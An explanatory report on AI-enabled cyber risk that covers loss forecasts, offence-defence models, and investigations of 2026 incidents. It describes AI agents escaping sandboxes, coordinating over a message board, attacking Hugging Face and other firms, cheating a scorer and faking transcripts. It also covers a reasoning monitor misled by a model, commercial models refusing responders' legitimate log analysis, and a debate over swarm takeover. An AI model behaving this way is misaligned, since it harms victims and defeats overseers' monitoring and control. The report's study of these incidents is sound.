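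Estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and spying by a leading state. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall came from the method. Suppose an analyst thinks a loss will probably be $1 million but sees a one-in-ten chance of $20 million. The average is $2.9 million. If a simulated expert then predicts $1.5 million and leaves out the rare $20 million loss, the average falls even though the typical loss has risen. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often made this kind of mistake.

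Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. One human expert seems to have overlooked the baseline, giving a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure without AI.

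Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They assumed that attackers could get around any safeguards, and they did not model how defenders would respond, so the estimates leave out effects like the faster patching in the hospital example. Models have also improved greatly since October 2025, so the estimates for an AI that solves every task are probably a better guide to late 2026 than the ones labelled current. The exercise is most useful for locating disagreements, because two advisers whose ransomware estimates differ tenfold can compare their inputs and may find that they disagree only about the number of gangs.

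### When one step is much harder than the rest

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimated the harm from one rarer kind of attack, worms that destroy or lock data. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The paper concluded that the hardest step by far is developing what it calls an "elite exploit", which works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and doesn't need anyone to click on anything.

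Halstead and Righetti's best evidence comes from a leak in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. Both could have been worse. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and the makers of NotPetya had meant to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions might have cost around $100 billion.

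They also think plenty of people would release a worm if they could. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly did so, until better security made it too difficult. This is reasonable evidence that some people will release worms for fun or fame, but it may not apply to professional criminals, who need their victims to be able to pay.

Halstead and Righetti surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters in each round. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months, with the model's weights freely available and no safeguards. In this scenario, the median estimated chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Respondents disagreed most about how willing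 states would be to launch such a worm and how capable moderately skilled hackers are.

The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti, who finished the survey before Anthropic announced Mythos, now consider those dates conservative. In their July report, they could not rule out that a Mythos-level model with published weights and no safeguards would be enough. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were published in November, which makes the survey's scenario less hypothetical. But the model matched Mythos 5 at taking over simulated networks, which is a different task from developing an elite exploit, so it remains unclear whether such a model would be enough.

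Neither approach works well for attacks that have never happened. If nobody has tried an attack, its baseline is zero, and tripling it still gives zero. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a report by Matthew van der Merwe on catastrophic attacks on the US power grid, meaning a blackout that affects about 100 million people for a week. Such a blackout would cause about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Analysts can still study which steps the attack would need, but past losses barely help them estimate its probability.

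### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Defenders can use AI too, so forecasters have to consider how the two sides' efforts interact. Scholars of war call this the *offence-defence balance*, roughly how easy it is to attack compared with defending. They have often expressed it as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars spent on attack to overcome one dollar spent on defence.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that the balance between attack and defense can change as both sides spend more. A country that builds a wall along half its border gets little protection, because an invader can go around it. If both sides double their spending, the wall may cover the whole border, and the invader's larger army may achieve less than the smaller one did.

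They applied the same reasoning to software flaws. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, an attacker finds *A* of them at random, and defenders find and repair *D* of them. The attacker can expect to be left with this many usable flaws:

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

The middle column of the table below shows this calculation for a system with ten flaws when both sides find the same number. The right-hand column changes one of Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumptions. Defenders still find the flaws, but they have installed only 60 per cent of the repairs by the time of the attack.

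| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they install 60% of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.0 |

When defenders repair flaws quickly, better tools for both sides help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps defenders, because they have already repaired more of what the attacker finds. When repairs are slow, defenders lose most of this later benefit. Even if they know about every flaw, they are worse off than when both sides knew about only half.

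The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although companies write new software all the time, and that attackers and defenders find flaws independently of each other. But if both use similar AI models, they may tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would favour defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous, but expected defenders to win decisively if they could ever find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

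More recent writers have mainly added doubts about repair and investment. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that AI flaw-finding will eventually favour defence, but that slow repairs will make 2026 and 2027 difficult. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the benefit to defenders depends on companies spending money on defence. AI could therefore make a large bank safer in the same year that it makes a small manufacturer less safe.

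*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) objects that the question of whether AI favors attackers or defenders may not be worth answering. People use "offense-defense balance" to mean how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do, or how much effort each side needs, and the goal is to help defenders whatever the answer. That is a fair point for someone designing security tools, but a government deciding whether to ask for a model's release to be delayed needs an answer, because delay helps only if defenders are likely to catch up in the meantime.

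### Which jobs AI speeds up

The National Academies consultation forecasts an early advantage for attackers and, with enough investment, possibly a later one for defenders. It bases this forecast on the work each side does. Attackers study a target, look for flaws, write exploits and trick employees. AI can compress these jobs into fewer steps, and agents can try unusual combinations that a person would not bother with. Defenders' work is harder to compress because much of it depends on several teams and on installing repairs safely.

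An invented example shows why the same tool can widen the gap. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, of which AI can speed up 28. A repair also takes 30 days, but AI can speed up only the ten that engineers spend finding the flaw and writing the fix. The other 20 are spent on testing, approval and waiting for a weekend when the company can restart its machines. If AI makes the work it can speed up ten times faster, the attack takes about five days and the repair 21, so the company is exposed for about 16 days instead of none.

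Those 20 days are partly a choice. A company that automates its tests and lets engineers install routine repairs without a meeting could cut them to four, and would then be about as fast as the attacker. A hospital with old scanners that only the manufacturer may update has less control over the delay.

An attacker needs to find only one way into a network. Once inside, the attacker has to succeed at every remaining step, so defenders can stop the attack by interrupting any one of them. Companies that can detect an intruder quickly are therefore in a better position than the consultation implies when it repeats the common argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once.

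In the longer term, the hope is that better AI will help defenders more than attackers, because defenders know more about their own systems. They can examine their source code, settings and logs, whereas an attacker usually has to work much of this out from outside. The National Academies experts imagine AI systems that share an up-to-date picture of the network and continuously look for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders. Restricting access to the most capable models might give defenders time to build such systems, but the experts don't expect restrictions to last, because similar models will spread.

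They do not predict when the advantage might shift, and they acknowledge that no widely accepted way exists to measure how well AI attacks or defends. "The short-term outlook is concerning, but the longer-term outlook is cautiously optimistic," one of them, Paul England, said in a press release by Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. England wants governments and companies to shorten the time before the outlook improves. A co-author, Nadya Bliss, warned that security will keep getting less attention than new capabilities unless somebody has a reason to pay for it.

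### Attacks observed in 2025 and 2026

Criminals and spies have already used AI for the tasks that the consultation expects it to speed up. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to SaferAI's estimates, cites a report from that year in which Anthropic described disrupting what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Google disclosed in 2026 that hackers had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw. Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, describes a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure, including one on US water systems in which the attackers used an exploitation script apparently written by AI. Experts told Sabin that hackers once needed a lot of time to understand the machinery in such places, and that AI has drastically cut that time.

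These cases support the reasoning about attackers' work, but they are much weaker evidence that AI has increased total losses. Attackers who used an AI-written script might have succeeded without it, and an analyst cannot tell from a handful of reported cases how many attempts there were or what share succeeded. The analyst would need those figures from before and after attackers adopted AI, as in the hospital table.

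There are probably more AI-assisted attacks than reported, and the gap may grow. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that skilled attackers may share less on public channels and stop using models hosted by AI companies, which can observe their customers. Some of the remaining evidence belongs to companies that may not publish it. A fall in reported cases could therefore mean that attackers have switched to running models on their own computers.

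### The "limited window"

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations published an open letter warning that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". According to Sabin, they think the window will last months. The signatories listed on OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and large buyers of security such as Citi and Visa.

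The letter's signatories urge every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and expect more of the software it buys. They want governments to pay for defence and share intelligence about attacks, and AI developers to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, along with money, training and practical help. But the signatories made no commitments of their own and set no deadlines, Sabin reports. Many of them would also profit from a rush to buy security products.

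Their timing is still plausible for the spread of capability. If models with published weights stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, anyone may be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. That date is a weaker guide to when losses will rise, because criminals also need time to adopt new tools and may find that old ones still work well enough.

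Halstead and Righetti asked about a similar window in their survey, in which trusted defenders would get unrestricted access to a model four months before its weights became public. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought this would reduce the danger from worms, but several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough. It might be enough for a software company that can repair its own products in days, but a small water utility would first have to find the money and someone to do the work.

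## Investigating incidents in which AI systems broke into computers

In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed break-ins that nobody had ordered. Both companies had been testing their models' hacking skills on practice targets, and some of the models also attacked real organisations. These incidents differ from the crimes considered in estimates of AI-assisted crime, which usually assume that a person chooses the victim.

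After a break-in, investigators try to establish what happened and in what order, which defence failed, who noticed, what evidence survives and what would have stopped it. They usually start with a timeline because it rules out explanations. For example, a password that leaked on Tuesday cannot explain an intrusion on Monday. Software companies often hold a "blameless postmortem", which focuses on why a mistake was easy to make, because staff who fear punishment may hide what they know.

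An AI intruder also leaves a written record of its reasoning at each step, which human intruders almost never do. Investigators relied heavily on these records in both cases, and Anthropic later retracted a conclusion because it had trusted them too readily.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased research model as agents on ExploitGym, a test whose 898 tasks measure whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working exploit. Some safeguards were switched off to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but some got around both restrictions. The timeline below draws mainly on OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

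| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another in a shared internal service during training; some reached the internet | One OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 26 June–4 July | Took administrator control of the service during a test | An alert on 27 June led staff to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
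| 5–7 July | | OpenAI found the compromise, took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's working systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
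| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's monitoring worked better than its response. Alerts in June and early July led staff to the right test, but staff let the test continue after the first alert and resumed testing two days after the second. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The early signs would have been easy to explain away, because agents told to hack are expected to behave oddly on a network.

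Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert was internal, but a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered it on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in when it found that Hugging Face had already replaced credentials the agents had collected. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder (2026).

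The agents took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets that its users download.

OpenAI's first statement left many questions unanswered. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". OpenAI then invited two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at the company and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

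OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent of them quickly took part.

Many of these agents had been given a task that nobody could complete. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22 per cent, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the answers. But they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it.

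This led the investigators to correct OpenAI's first explanation of why the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had written that the models did it to obtain test solutions, but METR's team concluded that the main purpose was to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the team could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

The agents also interfered with the evidence. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and the investigators found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined. The cases they found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, not people. But METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated tampering. Investigators of ordinary break-ins have the same problem when an intruder edits the logs, so they compare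 records from several places. Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 events was valuable partly because it came from the victim's side.

METR's inquiry had other limits. Its team used AI models, which often made mistakes, to read most of the transcripts. The team could not question the research model that did most of the hacking, and its remit did not cover activity in May or after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators wrote that they had noted any removals important to their conclusions.

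Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have prevented the attack, and removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the reason for it. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This result is encouraging for customers, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong.

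### The models that refused to help

While investigating the attack, Hugging Face's responders tried to use AI models to analyse the attacker's log, which meant sending the models large numbers of real attack commands. The commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because, Hugging Face wrote, the models' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) later identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

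The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. The analysis took hours, when it would normally have taken days.

Willison, the programmer whose discussion of prompt injection informed the British advice on privileges, thought this was the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the models that attacked, while other companies' safeguards obstructed the people cleaning up after the attack.

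The filters were not necessarily badly designed, because the same log could come from a victim trying to understand an attack or a criminal trying to improve one, and a criminal can easily claim to be the victim. A better solution is for providers to check who their customers are before an emergency. After the break-in, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme of this kind. Hugging Face did not want providers to abandon their safeguards, and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own equipment. This is less practical for a small hospital than for an AI company with suitable computers.

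### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and that six of them led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

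All the runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, the company behind the FrontierCyber benchmark. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and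 broke into one company's application.

Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its report. PyPI's security system removed the package automatically.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That is how often this kind of incident appeared in Anthropic's records, but it is a poor estimate of how often Claude would misbehave given the chance. Four of the six runs used the same exercise and hit the same company, so there were only three separate incidents, or one in about 47,000 runs. However, a model can attack an outside organisation only if it has a working connection and finds something to attack. An investigator judging its behaviour would divide by the number of runs in which both were true, which is probably much smaller than 141,006.

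The count was also too low. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found some that its search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. This brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of activities. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

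The wider search makes it less likely that Anthropic missed another serious case, although it relied on one of the company's own models to recognise misconduct by other models. The January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months, which shows that transcripts offer little protection if nobody reads them.

### Failed containment or misaligned behaviour?

Anthropic's July report treated its three incidents mainly as a failure of containment, in which someone left a connection open and the models followed their instructions. Several facts support this reading. The models had been told to break into a computer and wrongly assured that they could not reach a real one. Well-made practice ranges look realistic, so a convincing company website would not prove that the company existed. The models used basic techniques, worked only towards the flag and did not try to hide what they were doing.

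Much of the OpenAI case also fits this reading. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, long working times and a shared service they could use to communicate, and then did not act decisively on the alerts. A network security specialist could recommend useful fixes without forming a view of the agents' aims.

The models differed in what they did after they had reason to think that a target was real, and an open connection does not explain that behaviour. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real and carried on, in some cases reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The research model stopped when it eventually concluded that its target was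 unrelated to the exercise.

In July, Anthropic noted that the newest of the three models had behaved best, which was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. Later experiments cast doubt on this pattern. When researchers restarted the research model from points in its original transcript, it continued the attack on most attempts, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

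The experiments on Mythos 5 are the strongest evidence that its behaviour was misaligned, meaning it departed from what its developers intended. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each output from the run without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 per cent of these outputs to come from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent as real during the run. So the model could recognise the evidence, but it did not do so while pursuing the flag.

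The researchers then replayed the run from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, this time with more obvious signs that the network was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent, much as before. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the computer was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route to publishing the package, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

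Recent instructions had more effect than older ones. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when researchers reminded it immediately before its next action which systems it was allowed to access, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

Anthropic therefore withdrew its claim that the incidents were closer to operational failures. It now attributes them partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and admits that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. The new conclusion is better supported because the experiments measured what the model did when the evidence changed. However, the experiments were reconstructions, in which another model often simulated the network's replies and AI graders classified the results. Anthropic calls its evidence about the model's internal state weak.

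METR's investigators found similar evidence at OpenAI. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training that had rewarded some models for solving tasks by unintended means. Probing forbidden infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

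According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. This incident is also hard to explain as failed containment alone, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

An incident can involve both a security failure and bad behavior by the AI system. If a caseworker at a housing office finds the cash box unlocked and empties it, the office has a security problem and a dishonest employee. Either a locked box or an honest caseworker would have prevented the theft. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, but also that Claude should behave well when isolation fails.

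The two problems can also make each other worse. Anthropic tested whether a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it was misled by the model's argument that everything was simulated. The same false belief would therefore have defeated two layers of defence. Monitors designed to block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour, so they would have been a more independent layer.

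A company that treated the incident only as a containment failure would repair its test environment but might then release a model with the same tendencies. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If the company instead blamed only the model's behaviour, it might train a better-behaved model and test it in an equally insecure environment.

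OpenAI's case is worse than Anthropic's in several respects. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated, exploiting previously unknown flaws to get out and tampering with records, whereas each of Anthropic's models worked alone through a connection that was already open. Neither company found evidence that its models had any aim beyond succeeding at the task.

### Could a swarm of agents take over the internet?

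Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a much larger conclusion from the Hugging Face case in an essay published on 12 September 2026, arguing that the AI industry should slow down. He warned that a more capable version of OpenAI's swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a large collection of hijacked computers that one operator controls) within six to 12 months, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Amodei also committed Anthropic to the first step of a three-part plan for slowing down, whatever its competitors did.

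Many security practitioners objected. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects some of the most detailed criticisms, which concern different parts of the argument.

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, takes the July incidents seriously, but he objects to the argument people have built on them that AI can hack everything, so it will control everything, so it will kill everyone. None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. An intruder who has a power company's passwords, for example, may still not know how to operate its equipment. Guerrero-Saade also thinks the argument distracts businesses and the maintainers of free software from strengthening their systems, and policymakers from discussing solutions.

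His criticism is strongest against predictions of extinction. Amodei's botnet warning depends only on the first step and part of the second, and an attack could do enormous damage without giving anyone lasting control.

Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, saw no chance of Anthropic's best models escaping and operating in the wild. He said the most capable models need extremely expensive, specialised machines, and that "those supercomputers essentially only exist in datacenters", so a model that copied its weights to a million home computers would have nowhere to run. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety and had told CBS News that people could not "unplug" a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers.

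One reply is that a weaker model might be enough. In *Import AI 467*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a prototype virus from researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. It uses models with published weights to break into computers, then runs those models on the victims' graphics processors to plan further infections. The prototype shows that a self-supporting AI worm is possible in principle, but it does not contradict Tait, who was talking about the most capable models.

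A botnet also does not need a copy of the model on every hijacked machine. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers while they controlled servers at Hugging Face remotely. An attacker could likewise run the model in one data centre and put small, ordinary programs on the hijacked machines. Those machines would not need the hardware to run the model, but somebody could find the central model and switch it off.

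In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, described a swarm of AI agents' need for computing power as "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Ordinary botnets cost little to run once they have spread, whereas a swarm of agents keeps consuming computing power. The provider of a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut it off, and an attacker who instead uses a model with published weights has to pay for the computers.

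The AI Security Institute's results give a rough idea of how tight that constraint is. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the institute's hardest practice network for a median of $168 in 15.4 hours. At that rate, attacking a million such networks would cost about $168 million and require about 21,000 agents running for a month. A criminal gang would struggle to pay for that, and a commercial provider would have a good chance of noticing it. A large state could afford it, and the cost would be small compared with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so expense alone does not rule out Amodei's scenario.

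Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that harmful behaviour by AI systems can be managed. He wants companies to monitor agents, limit their permissions, detect unusual activity and build in stronger safeguards, and he accepts that this will somewhat reduce speed and capability. The Hugging Face case partly supports him, because OpenAI's monitoring produced warnings that could have prevented the attack. But it also shows that a leading AI company can have such controls and fail to use them well. These controls also do little about a hostile group that runs agents on its own computers and does not want to restrain them.

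The most direct criticism of the forecast came from Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called it "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break into so many systems, how the botnet would survive, or how it would escape law enforcement. Martin also thought the forecast assumed there would be no monitoring. More generally, he objected to AI executives who present rogue behaviour as inevitable and issue dire warnings while disclosing little. In effect, he was asking for a threat model, which is needed to tell which step is least likely and which defence would be most useful.

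Others agreed that the claim was too vague. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify asked what "take over" meant, and told Sabin that a complete takeover would be nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. The agents at OpenAI had also been working with their safety filters switched off, so their behaviour may not show how the models available to customers would behave.

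Some practitioners thought the danger was real even if the wording was careless. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, another security firm, argued that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. Researchers at the company Calif had recently used AI models to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to a victim's contacts without anyone clicking anything.

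Amodei forecasts that a swarm could seize and hold the entire internet, and that it could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The critics have good reasons to doubt the first claim, but the second is easier to imagine. Halstead and Righetti estimated that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms might have cost around $100 billion, and those worms used no AI and came nowhere near controlling the whole internet. A minister could therefore prepare for a very destructive attack without accepting the prediction of a takeover.

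The forecast covers March to September 2027, so it is too early to score. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the practice network in December makes rapid break-ins more plausible. But it provides little evidence about whether a swarm could stay in place after defenders started looking for it, which Martin thought was the least explained part of the forecast.

### The Binance theft

A few weeks after this argument, people carried out a much more costly attack. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's report on Binance's own investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and, at some point, hijacked an AI tool.

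The AI tool involved in the Binance hack was one of the company's own. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the victim's AI was the only new element of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI.

An investigator can handle most of this case with familiar methods. The thieves wanted money, chose their victim and deceived people to reach it. The AI tool matters mainly as equipment with access to something valuable, so the investigator does not need to ask whether it had aims of its own. The useful questions are those the housing office had to answer about its assistant, such as what the tool could reach, whose instructions it would follow and who could stop it.

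Segal's argument does not imply that AI made no difference. A single new step can be decisive if the thieves had no other way past that point, such as a stolen password. To judge how much the step mattered, investigators would have to establish what the hijacked tool allowed the thieves to do and whether they already had another way to reach the money.

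## Checking developers' assurances: standards, audits and reporting duties

Investigators can examine logs after a break-in, but before one, a minister or a customer may have little more than the developer's word that its model is well tested and its weights are safe. Security specialists use *assurance* to mean evidence from tests, audits or inspections that such claims are true.

Governments have wanted assurance about computer security since the 1960s, when time-sharing let several people use one machine at once and defence agencies worried about who could read classified files. Many experts wanted to set security standards and test systems against them. Stewart Baker reviews this history in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study for Microsoft, and writes that standards and testing are still the closest thing to an answer, but "at best a partial success".

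### The Orange Book

In August 1983, the US Department of Defense published its criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. The Orange Book sorted systems into classes. A C2 system had to record what users did and let them control who could read their files. From B1 upwards, the system also had to enforce military secrecy rules by labelling each file, for example as "Secret", and stopping programs from copying Secret material to where uncleared people could read it. The highest class, A1, required a mathematical check of the design.

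Government staff and contractors tested products for a centre at the National Security Agency, and taxpayers paid. The testers had no reason to be lenient with vendors, because the government was going to rely on the products. The scheme still failed, for reasons Steven Lipner sets out in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later led Microsoft's work on secure development.

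One problem was the wording. The drafters had worked together for years and knew what they meant by phrases such as "named objects", but testers and vendors argued over how to apply them. They disagreed, for example, about whether a channel between two running programs was a named object. An online forum for these disputes collected more than 2,500 entries. An early draft had given an IBM product as an example of C2, but in 1984 the testers rated it C1. Testers also began to demand design documents that the criteria did not clearly require for the lower classes. Vendors hired people to write these documents, which their own programmers did not use.

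The process was also slow. Ross Anderson of Cambridge University wrote in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, that an evaluation could take two or three years, so approved products were always out of date. If an AI evaluation took as long, the model would probably be out of use by the time the evaluation ended.

The centre's largest mistake was to expect that vendors would start at C2 and move up to the higher classes as customers asked for labelled files. Commercial customers did not want them, and in a Navy experiment, an email system built on the same rules was almost unusable. Of the 76 evaluations that Lipner lists from 1984 to 1998, some of them repeats, only 15 were at B2 or above. By the late 1990s, outside researchers were regularly finding flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better under attack than others.

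Lipner concludes that the harm probably outweighed the good. Most large vendors added the C2 features, but they might have done so without the Orange Book. The case is a warning against relying on independent testers alone, because these testers spent years checking for features that few customers wanted.

### When the vendor pays the tester

In the late 1990s the United States and its allies replaced their national schemes with the Common Criteria. Under this system, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, which checks the product against a "protection profile", a list of security requirements for products of that type. A government body then decides whether to issue a certificate.

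In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) point out that vendors will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Governments can withdraw a careless laboratory's licence, but Murdoch and his colleagues knew of no government that had done so. Laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business.

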